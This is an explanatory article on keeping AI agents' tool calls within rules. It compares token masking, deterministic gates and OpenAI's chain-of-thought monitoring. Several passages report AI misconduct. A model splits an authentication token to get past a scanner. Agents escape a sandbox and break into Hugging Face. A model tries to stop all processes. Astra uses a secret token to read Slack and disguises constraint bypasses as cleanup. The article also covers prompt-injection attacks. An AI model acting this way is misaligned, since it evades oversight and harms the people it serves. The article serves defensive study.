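A reader of the Numerail post similarly replied that projection onto a convex region isn't necessarily the best choice for every application. Projection makes most sense when a small change in a number has a small effect, as with an arm's speed. For refunds and doses, the software could instead refuse the action and suggest the nearest permitted numbers. The agent could then choose the 180-dollar refund and the 20-dollar voucher, or ask a person what to do.

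## Removing forbidden tool calls during text generation in the Auton framework

A gate refuses a forbidden tool call after the model has written it. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a February 2026 paper from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, proposes preventing the model from writing the call. While the model generates text, the software running it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero.

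The paper argues that checking finished calls is fragile because the rules have to cover every possible violation. Auton's own rules have the same weakness, since any action they don't exclude remains possible. A company can reduce the problem by listing permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, but it can also do that with a gate that checks finished calls.

### The constraint manifold and the safe policy

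Auton starts from the set A of all actions the agent could take, such as every valid statement in SQL, the standard database language. The company supplies the rules, and the constraint manifold C contains the actions in A that satisfy all of them.

The paper cites robotics research on ATACOM for the idea of projection, but C is a collection of separate pieces of text, not a smooth surface.

Auton therefore projects the whole policy instead of moving one action to the nearest permitted one. It removes the forbidden actions and divides the probabilities of the others by their total:

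π_safe(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z(s) if a is in C, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy π gives to the actions in C. Suppose a customer's 260-dollar lamp arrives broken, and the shop's model gives 0.6 to the forbidden 260-dollar refund, 0.3 to asking a manager and 0.1 to a 200-dollar refund. Z is then 0.4, and the new probabilities are 0.75 for asking a manager and 0.25 for the smaller refund. Asking a manager is still three times as likely as the smaller refund. According to the paper, the projection always preserves the order of the safe actions. This is true of the formula because it divides every safe action's probability by the same number.

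The division can also magnify very small probabilities. If the model gives 99% of its probability to forbidden actions, the formula multiplies the rest by 100, so the agent carries out something that the model would almost never have chosen. If the model gives no probability to any allowed action, Z is 0 and the formula is undefined.

The paper reports no experiments. It supports this method only by argument and gives no violation rate, task success rate or running time.

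### What token masking does to the probabilities

Auton implements π_safe with token masking. At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Auton's runtime sets the logit to minus infinity for any token that would lead to a forbidden action. Softmax then gives those tokens a probability of zero and divides the probability they would have had among the remaining tokens.

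The paper concludes that every action the agent produces is in C, which is true if the mask is correct. But it also presents masking as a way to implement the formula for π_safe, and masking and the formula can give very different results.

Suppose an agent can archive old data, delete a temporary database called "scratch", or delete the live database, called "production". The only rule forbids deleting production. The agent's model first writes "delete" with probability 0.6 or "archive" with probability 0.4. After "delete", it writes "production" with probability 0.99 or "scratch" with probability 0.01.

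The original policy therefore deletes production with probability 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 and deletes scratch with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The two allowed actions have a total probability of 0.406, which gives the π_safe column below.

| Action | Original policy | π_safe | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete production | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete scratch | 0.6% | 1.5% | 60% |
| Archive | 40% | 98.5% | 40% |

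The mask removes nothing at the first step, because both "delete" and "archive" can begin an allowed action. The model still writes "delete" 60% of the time. At the second step the mask removes "production", and the model has to write "scratch".

The original policy made archiving about 67 times as likely as deleting scratch, but the mask makes deleting scratch more likely than archiving. The claim about order therefore holds for π_safe but not for the implementation. The company's rule permits both actions, but deleting a database that the agent would otherwise almost never have deleted can do damage that the rule does not cover.

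### Why masking differs from the formula

In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) study masks that come from a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. They prove that every output the model finishes under such a mask is valid. They also prove that the probabilities of those outputs generally differ from the ones they would have if the model generated text without the mask and discarded the invalid outputs.

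To get the exact probability of a token v, the runtime would need to calculate

p(v) × h(v) / h,

where p(v) is the model's original probability for the token. The number h(v) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output after writing v, if it continued without a mask, and h is the same probability before it writes v. In the database example, h is 0.406, h(delete) is 0.01 and h(archive) is 1. The exact probability of "delete" is therefore 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.406, or about 1.5%. A mask only checks whether h(v) is above zero, so it treats "delete" and "archive" alike although one leads to a forbidden action 99 times in 100.

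Alpay and Senturk show that masking is exact at a given step only if h(v) is the same for every token that the mask allows. They also give an upper limit on the error, which they measure by KL divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At any one step, it can't exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h(v) to the smallest. For the first token in the database example, that limit is ln(100) ≈ 4.6, and the actual divergence is about 1.9.

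Masking distorts the probabilities less in their own counterexample than in the database example. It gives a 40% probability to an output that should have about 6%, but it doesn't change which of the two valid outputs is more likely.

Masking works well when a single early token separates the forbidden actions from the allowed ones. If the company banned all deletions, the mask would remove "delete" at the first step and the agent would always archive, which matches the formula. The distortion is worst when a call begins like many allowed calls and becomes forbidden only near the end. Tool calls often have this form, because the tool's name comes first and a dangerous recipient or file name comes later.

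### Refusing a call and drawing again

A simple filter can produce π_safe exactly. The runtime lets the model write a complete action, discards it if it is forbidden, and has the model try again from the same starting point. In the database example, the probability that the first allowed action is "archive" is

0.4 + 0.594 × 0.4 + 0.594² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.594) ≈ 0.985.

The model needs 1/0.406, or about 2.5, tries on average. Generating first and checking afterwards, the design the Auton paper rejects, can therefore follow the paper's formula more closely than the paper's mask does.

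This works only if the policy stays the same between attempts, so the runtime has to discard the forbidden call without adding it to the conversation. If the gate returns an error message, the message changes what the model writes next. This often helps the agent, but the resulting distribution is no longer π_safe. The model must also choose its tokens at random. With the common setting that always picks the most likely token, it would write the same forbidden call every time.

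Redrawing takes a lot of computation when allowed actions are rare. If the model wrote an allowed action once in a thousand attempts, the runtime would need a thousand attempts on average. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach computationally prohibitive and adds that a fixed number of attempts might produce no valid output. But a tool call is usually short, and the runtime can reuse its processing of the conversation for each new attempt, so a few extra tries add relatively little computation. If twenty tries all produce forbidden calls, the agent should probably stop and ask a person anyway.

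### A learned correction to the mask

Özgü and colleagues propose a way to keep the speed of masking and remove most of the distortion. They illustrate this distortion with a grammar that allows 17 strings of five binary digits, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that picks each digit at random should produce each allowed string 1/17 of the time. With a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because it still starts with 0 half the time and can then only add zeros.

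The exact correction is h(v), but calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid way to continue, which is intractable for realistic outputs. The researchers' system, SHIM, estimates it instead:

1. The model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask, and SHIM records whether each one turned out to be valid.
2. A small statistical model learns to predict validity from the next token and from the position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks.
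3. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the score of each token that the mask allows.

In the database example, SHIM would learn that outputs starting with "delete" are rarely valid and would lower that token's probability at the first step. It never restores a token the mask has removed, so every output stays valid.

In tests on grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the KL divergence from the exact distribution with the full versions of SHIM was between a fifth and a quarter of what it was with masking alone. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp, an earlier method that corrects the probabilities by repeated sampling, took up to 20 times as long. The researchers did not test tool calls or security rules. SHIM also needs new training data for each grammar and each language model, which would be a burden for a system like Sapien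 that writes new rules for every request.

### Rules that a mask can express

Masking requires checking whether an unfinished call can still become an allowed one, which is practical for rules that a grammar can describe. Alpay and Senturk allow a token if the text so far, plus that token, begins at least one valid string. Such a grammar can limit the agent to certain tools, fix the recipient of an email or require a database query to start with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data.

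It can also express the shop's 200-dollar cap, but the refund may not be the amount the shop expects. Suppose the model writes whole-dollar amounts one digit at a time and is about to refund 260 dollars. The mask allows "2" and then "6", because 26 is a permitted amount. It removes the final "0", so the model has to end the number there, and the customer receives 26 dollars. A gate would have refused the 260-dollar refund, and projection onto the nearest permitted number would have paid 200.

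The way a grammar is written can also affect how quickly software computes the mask. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same masks but may require very different amounts of work. For example, one grammar for all strings of the letters a and b requires a constant amount of work per token. Another requires work per token that grows with the square of the text's length if the software tracks every possible parse.

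Many of the most important rules depend on facts outside the call. Auton defines each rule as c(a), a function of the action alone, so a rule can't require an agent to read an order before refunding it. The paper's masking function also takes the situation, s, as an input, but the paper defines s as the true state of the outside world, including database contents. The agent can't observe this state directly, and the paper doesn't explain how the mask would obtain it.

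Suppose the shop limits each refund to the price of the order. A gate receives the finished call, looks up the order's price and compares it with the refund amount. A mask needs the price before the model writes the amount, so the runtime would have to pause after the order number, query the database and build a new mask for the digits that follow.

This could be worse if the amount came before the order number. If the model wrote 180, the mask would allow the number of any order that cost at least 180 dollars, and the model might have to pick another customer's order to complete the call. The database could also change in the meantime, so the shop would still need to check the call when it runs.

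Auton also gives a ban on leaking personal data as an example of a rule that C could contain. The text of a query often does not show whether it breaks that rule. For example, a request for the "notes" column of an orders table might return nothing sensitive at one company but home addresses at another.

### Switching tools on and off in Manus

Manus, a general-purpose agent that can browse the web and run commands, uses masking for a simpler purpose. Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that Manus masks the names of tools the agent should not use at a particular stage but leaves their descriptions in the prompt. AgentCore and GitLab instead remove forbidden tools from the list the model receives.

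Ji's main reason is cost. The software that runs a model can store its processing of a prompt and reuse it at the next step, as long as the beginning stays the same. Tool descriptions usually come near the beginning, so adding or removing one forces the model to process everything after it again. Manus reads about 100 tokens for each token it writes, and a typical task takes around 50 tool calls. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a million stored input tokens cost $0.30, and a million new ones cost $3. Removing a tool can also confuse the model if earlier parts of the conversation still mention it.

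A state machine, a program that tracks which stage the agent has reached, decides what to allow. Manus can enforce its decision by writing the beginning of the model's reply:

- If the model may either answer or call a tool, Manus starts an ordinary reply.
- If the model must call some tool, Manus also writes the marker that opens a tool call.
- If the model must use a particular group of tools, Manus writes the start of the tool's name as well.

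The last option works because related tools share a name prefix, which is `browser_` for every browser tool and `shell_` for every command-line tool. When the user sends a new message, Manus makes the agent reply before it takes any further action.

This use largely avoids the distortion in the database example. If Manus writes `browser_` and every browser tool is allowed, any browser tool name the model chooses next is valid, so no later step removes an option that an earlier token left open.

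Ji presents masking as a way to make the agent stable and cheap to run, and does not claim that it provides security. Restricting the agent to `shell_` tools does not limit which commands it may run. Ji also gives no measurements of how much masking improved the agent's choices.

### When the right choice is to call no tool

A mask that allows only tool names prevents an agent from answering a question, asking for more information or doing nothing, even when it should. Auton's formula carries a similar risk, because the paper defines A as the set of actions with side effects, such as changing a database or sending a message. The probabilities in π_safe always add up to 1, so the agent must always take some action in C. A developer therefore must make sure C includes a harmless option for every situation.

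Including that option does not fully solve the problem. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 400 questions in English and Korean. Each question came with ten tools. For half of the questions, one of the tools was suitable, and for the other half, the correct answer was "None". The mask allowed the ten tool names and "None".

Every model picked the right tool more often with the mask than with unrestricted generation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, for example, picked correctly on 45.0% of the English questions with the mask and 33.8% without it. But the mask made the models worse at declining when no tool was suitable. The drop was statistically clear in four of the six combinations of model and language, and the largest was 29.5 percentage points. None of the six showed a clear improvement.

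A likely reason is that a model can decline in many ways. It might start with "None", "Sorry" or "There is no suitable tool". The mask removes every opening except "None" and the tool names, and some of the lost probability goes to the tools. Lee found some support for this. The amount of probability that the mask removed at the first token strongly predicted the loss in accuracy, but only when the mask removed more than about half.

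Lee also measured the mask's effect separately from that of a limit that stopped the models after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered the rate of correct "None" answers by 20 points, and adding the mask restored 19.5 points. Most of this apparent benefit came from making the output readable. Across all the models, the mask corrected 698 wrong answers on questions where "None" was right, and in 545 of those cases the earlier output had contained no readable answer.

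These models are much smaller than the ones behind most commercial agents, and larger models might lose less. Still, the shop's agent would face the same kind of choice whenever a customer asked a question none of its tools could answer. A developer could measure how much probability the mask removes and have the agent ask a person when the mask removes a lot.

### Formatting rules that suppress tool calls

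A mask can also cause the opposite failure by blocking a tool the agent needs. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a working business agent. The developers had given the agent search tools and required its final answer to follow a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields that structured text must contain. The agent produced correctly formatted answers but stopped searching.

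The researchers traced the cause in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang turned the schema into a mask and applied it from the first token. An answer in the required format must start with a curly bracket, while a tool call from a Qwen model starts with an angle bracket. The mask removed the angle bracket, so the model could not begin a tool call. Some models still didn't call a tool even when the developers set an option that required one.

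The answers could look convincing. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" although it had not searched. In another output, a field of the correct type contained a statement that a search was necessary, but no search followed. If the shop's agent had the same fault, it might invent a delivery date because it could not call read_order. Its log would show no violations of the shop's rules because it would contain no tool calls.

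Li and colleagues fixed the problem by using two passes. The model first calls whatever tools it needs without the schema, then writes its final answer with the schema enforced. They report that this restored tool calls and kept the answers in the required format. They ran each test only five times per model, but the explanation of the failure comes from tracing SGLang's code and does not depend on those results.

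### Applying the rules to a whole call at once

All the masks so far work from left to right, so they can't revise "delete" if the next word turns out to be a problem. Diffusion language models instead start with a sequence of random or blank tokens and refine the whole sequence over many steps, so a later part of a call can still affect an earlier part.

*Only What You've Signed up For*, published in October 2026, uses this property in a system called CoDA. Suppose a user asks an agent to share a report with Alice, and a hidden instruction in a document tells the agent to share it with Eve instead. At each refinement step, CoDA does the following:

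1. The model predicts a probability for every token at every position.
2. CoDA takes the most likely sequence and finds the parts that the rules cover, such as the tool's name and the recipient.
3. It changes the probabilities in those parts as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, so that only permitted values remain.
4. The model uses the corrected probabilities in its next refinement.

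CoDA has to treat a name as a unit. If the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and the model writes them as "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob", a mask that checked each position separately would also allow "Alob". CoDA therefore stores the complete permitted names in a tree and keeps only combinations that match one of them. If it corrects a tool's name, it also reopens the arguments for revision, because they may have belonged to the old tool.

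The researchers tested CoDA on AgentDojo with an attacker that could revise each injection up to 100 times after seeing how the agent responded. The table shows the results for the DiffusionGemma model. People checked and revised one set of rules over several rounds. Three commercial language models each wrote another set using only the user's request and the tool descriptions.

| Successful attacks | No rules | Rules checked by people | Rules written by a model |
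|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |

With human-checked rules, the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack in Slack and Workspace than without rules. In Travel, completed tasks rose from 25.2% to 68.8%, largely because the attacks no longer diverted the agent. In Banking, they fell from 54.2% to 44.4%. The researchers describe these rules as an upper bound because they refined some of them using results from development tests.

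The successful attacks in Banking show how much CoDA depends on the rules it receives. For example, the banking version can't restrict an argument to a value that the agent must first look up in a file or tool result. If this version can't work out any permitted value from the user's request, it leaves the argument unrestricted. The Travel and Workspace versions are stricter, because they withhold a tool that acts on such a value until an approved lookup has supplied it.

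The researchers also tried applying the same rules only once, at the last refinement step. Attacks still almost never succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In Slack it completed 35.5%, compared with 66.7% when CoDA applied the rules throughout, and in Banking it completed none. Early correction evidently gives the model time to adapt the rest of the call. This test doesn't show how CoDA compares with a gate, because a gate refuses the call and lets the agent write a new one, while the last-step version overwrites parts of a finished call.

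## What a gate cannot tell about the reasoning, and how OpenAI monitors it

When a gate lets a refund through, the shop knows that the refund complied with its rules, but not whether the agent had a good reason to pay it. Some developers therefore also check the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI does this with its own models and has published tests of how well it works.

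### What a correct gate proves

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a gate's guarantee as a theorem. Their gate has a finite list A of action types and a function

σ(a, params, ctx) → {allow, deny}.

Here a is the type of action, params are its arguments, and ctx is the context, such as the user's identity and the security labels on the data. The model proposes an action from the list, ordinary code computes σ, and a separate program turns an allowed proposal into a real tool call.

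Theorem 4.1 assumes that σ is deterministic and contains no language model, and that every action goes through it. Under these assumptions, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if it is missing from A or σ denies it.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a denied action can't run if every action goes through σ and only allowed actions continue. The hard part is building a system that meets those assumptions. The theorem is still useful because it covers every possible output, including responses to attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone tried.

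The theorem leaves out the agent's reasoning, because σ doesn't take it as an input. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They distinguish authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions don't run, from overall safety, and note that a user allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones.

The paper is less careful about the gate's log, which it describes as a record of which actions the agent took and why. In the paper's own example, the log contains the gate's refusal and the data labels that led to it. Those entries explain why the gate refused the action, but not why the agent attempted it.

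### A permitted refund based on a misread order

Suppose an order contains a $180 lamp and an $18 cushion, and the shop's $200 cap applies. The agent's request can be allowed or forbidden, and its reasoning can be sound or unsound.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The lamp arrived broken. The agent reads its price correctly and refunds 180 dollars. | The cushion arrived torn. The agent reads the lamp's price by mistake and refunds 180 dollars. |
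| Forbidden | A 260-dollar lamp from another order arrived broken. Nobody has told the agent about the cap, so it requests 260 dollars. | An email falsely claims that the manager has suspended the cap. The agent believes it and requests 260 dollars. |

The gate's response differs between the rows but not between the columns. Both allowed refunds leave the same entry in its log, although the customer with the torn cushion received 162 dollars too much. The gate also gives the same refusal to both forbidden requests, even though the customer with the 260-dollar lamp has a good claim that a manager should look at.

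A better rule would catch some of these mistakes. The shop could require the agent to name the item in each refund call and have the gate look up that item's price, much as the airline's cancellation gate read the fare from the reservation. The gate would then refuse a call to refund 180 dollars for the cushion. But if the agent misread the complaint and named the lamp instead, the call would match the order record and the gate would allow it. Catching that mistake would require checking the call against the meaning of the customer's email.

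Unsound reasoning can also lead to the right payment. If the lamp and the cushion had cost the same, the payment would have been correct even though the agent read the wrong line. The shop would have no reason to investigate until the agent made the same mistake on an order where the prices differed.

### Causes, facts and aims

"Verifying the reasoning" can mean checking what caused the action, whether the agent had its facts right, or what it was trying to achieve.

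Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. An agent might write that it gave a refund because a photo shows a tear, when it would have refunded any customer who sounded angry enough. The shop could test this by running the agent many times on the same case, changing only the tone of the email. If angry emails get more refunds and the reasoning never mentions tone, the reasoning leaves out a cause. A recording of one session isn't enough to tell, because it shows only one version of the case.

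Facts are easier to check because software can compare a statement such as "the cushion cost 180 dollars" with the order record and redo any arithmetic. A person or another model has to check other steps, such as deciding whether a tear happened in transit.

The agent's aim can be unacceptable even when its facts are right. It might grant a valid refund because that is the quickest way to end the conversation and get a good rating. With that aim, it would also grant invalid refunds. A reviewer has to compare the reasoning with what the shop wanted, preferably over many steps. No database contains the correct answer, so this check always involves judgment.

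Passing one check is weak evidence that an agent would pass the others. A faithful and accurate chain of thought can describe a plan to steal, and an agent with good aims can misread an order.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, describes such monitoring as promising but fragile, and cautions that the written text doesn't show all of a model's reasoning.

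In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations in 24 test environments to measure how much a monitor can learn. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In each test, an agent does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. The tests use three designs:

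- In an intervention test, researchers change one thing, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to work out which steps the agent took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

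Intervention tests come closest to checking causes, and some outcome-property tests check for signs of a bad goal. None of the designs directly tests whether the agent has its facts right. A process test measures whether the monitor can identify the agent's steps, and the monitor could do this perfectly even if the agent had misread the order.

The score has to penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the evaluations, proposed a new measure for this, which OpenAI calls g-mean². The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product, so its square is simply

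g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. OpenAI adjusts the estimates for intervention tests, where random variation can hide the effect of a hint.

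In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, with clear exceptions, including very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user). An agent that pays refunds to please insistent customers might be just as hard to catch.

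OpenAI also tried asking the agent about its behaviour afterwards, for example whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. This helped, but the reasoning the agent wrote before answering the question was more useful for monitoring than the answer. A developer can save such questions for suspicious sessions. The replies still come from the same model, so they may not be faithful either.

Using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer can also make the reasoning more readable. OpenAI found that this could nearly match a larger model's performance and make monitoring easier, though it takes more computation. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

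OpenAI released some of its tests and code in April 2026 so other developers could measure their own models. The results so far come mainly from OpenAI, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

In its December results, OpenAI reported no material loss of monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that larger runs might have a different effect.

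Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease. OpenAI compared the new model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that read different parts of the record. All the monitors also had access to the agent's inputs.

| What the monitor reads | Monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
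| Actions, outputs and tool results only | Higher |
| Chain of thought and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely disappeared in several tests but remained in one about destructive actions and one about health questions.

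The improvement for monitors that read only actions is smaller than it looks. In two tests the gain was real, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, the researchers told both models to leak confidential figures secretly, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them in a more obvious place. OpenAI traced two more of the gains to errors by the monitor and to quirks of the tests. On average, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those limited to actions.

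Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. OpenAI does not plan to offer a version with reasoning switched off, but this ability still matters when the model writes very little reasoning. Looking up an order and refunding a cushion takes little thought, so a monitor may have almost no reasoning to check for a shop's most common decisions.

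OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests showed that it misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its own coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

A monitor counted the flags, and OpenAI's other tests had shown that Astra gives monitors less information, so some of the decrease could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole decrease, since many serious violations, such as deleting data, are visible in the actions themselves. Astra also showed more awareness that it might be in a test (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%), but the difference in flags remained when OpenAI left those tasks out.

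### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

The health test is the clearest example of unfaithful reasoning. When the researchers changed a detail in the question, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that detail. Similarly, a shop agent might grant refunds more often when customers insist, while its reasoning mentions only the returns policy. Everything it says about the policy could be true, so checking the facts would not reveal that the customer's insistence affected the decision.

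A model's wording can partly hide why it acted. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning in Astra, but not necessarily a deliberate attempt to mislead. A monitor that looks for admissions will miss more workarounds when they are described as cleanup, even if the actions are the same.

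OpenAI also measures whether a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. The title of an earlier OpenAI account, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, doesn't fit Astra. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

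In one example, the researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct answer. The text evidently did not contain the reasoning that produced the answer. The example shows that readable text before an action need not explain the action, though it doesn't show that Astra writes such unrelated text without being told to.

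### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward often comes from an automated grader that scores its results. Suppose the grader also read the chain of thought and lowered the score whenever the shop's agent wrote "I'll skip checking the order". The agent might learn to check the order, or it might learn to skip the check without writing the sentence. Either change would improve the score, but the second would remove a monitor's best evidence that the agent had skipped the check.

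OpenAI therefore treats the chain of thought as a private workspace during training and tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there. Its case for monitoring depends on this, because training then favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good result, which makes the text more likely to contain the real steps.

Training still puts indirect pressure on a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that limits on time or length reward a model for writing less. A model may also score better if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to end in poor results.

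Astra's results suggest that keeping graders away from the chain of thought isn't enough to stop a model from gaining control over it. OpenAI is fairly confident that nothing in Astra's training put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating the cause, but has found that the increase correlates with the model's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

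OpenAI is also quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the increase. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because they feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

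OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents could record whether graders had access to the chain of thought, which an outsider can't learn from the finished model.

### Monitoring a whole session

OpenAI changed what it monitors after problems with an internal model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so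 the scanner never processed the whole token.

A rule about sequences of actions could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it. Schneider's work on monitors shows that such a rule can be enforced in principle, but it doesn't help anyone foresee the next trick. OpenAI concluded that a safety system should also assess what outcome a series of actions is leading towards.

The question was easy to answer in this case because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor reading the session would have had that statement, while a gate had only two harmless-looking strings to check. A model that wrote as little as Astra often does might not have stated its aim.

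OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole session. When the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

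OpenAI gives no numbers for this test, and one of the missed cases raises doubts about how it rates severity. The model tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, which could have destroyed other work, but the command timed out before it ran. Rating the attempt as minor because it failed seems generous.

According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, later versions of the system first use probes to look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate a full transcript before alerting a person. The probes don't need the model to write anything down, so they could be a backup when the chain of thought is short.

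OpenAI tested the system on a recording of July's Hugging Face incident. In that test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a separate incident in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

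These times are short compared with an intrusion that takes days, but they would be far too long to stop a refund, which the payment service completes in seconds. A monitor that raises an alarm afterwards can limit further damage, but it can't provide the guarantee in Theorem 4.1.

OpenAI relies primarily on training models to behave well and uses monitoring as an additional layer of defence, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The overview also acknowledges that OpenAI needs methods of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

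Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which builds the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. The commentary also argues that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

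### The case for relying on gates

The argument for using gates alone is that if every effect goes through a tool call, an agent's mistaken belief does no damage until the agent acts on it, and the gate checks each action. Anything the shop finds unacceptable about a refund should show up in the refund itself, its recipient or the order it belongs to, so the shop can write a rule about those facts without knowing what the agent was thinking.

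This approach also avoids depending on unreliable evidence. The chain of thought may omit the real cause of an action, and a persuasive but false explanation can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic built the reasoning-blind classifier for Claude Code with this in mind. A numerical cap applies no matter how well the agent argues. Bhattarai and Vu consider even a 5% attack success rate unacceptable when a single success can expose credentials, and none of the monitors OpenAI describes guarantees a rate of zero.

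Gates also limit how much money bad reasoning can cost. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and bases 1% of them on a misreading. With the 200-dollar cap, those ten refunds can cost the shop at most 2,000 dollars a day. The shop can decide whether that loss is worth preventing, or lower the cap, without first having to find out how the model reasons.

Bhattarai and Vu make the strongest technical case for gates, but they don't claim that gates are enough for overall safety. They expect better training to deal with harm from authorised actions. They also concede that there may be no general way to decide whether an action is safe, and they claim only that gates can enforce rules people have written.

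### The case for looking further

Permitted actions can be wrong in ways that no rule describes, as many of the incorrect airline calls in *Think Before You Act* were. In a more serious example from OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The environment allowed each step, but the user had not asked Astra to use the token or read the messages.

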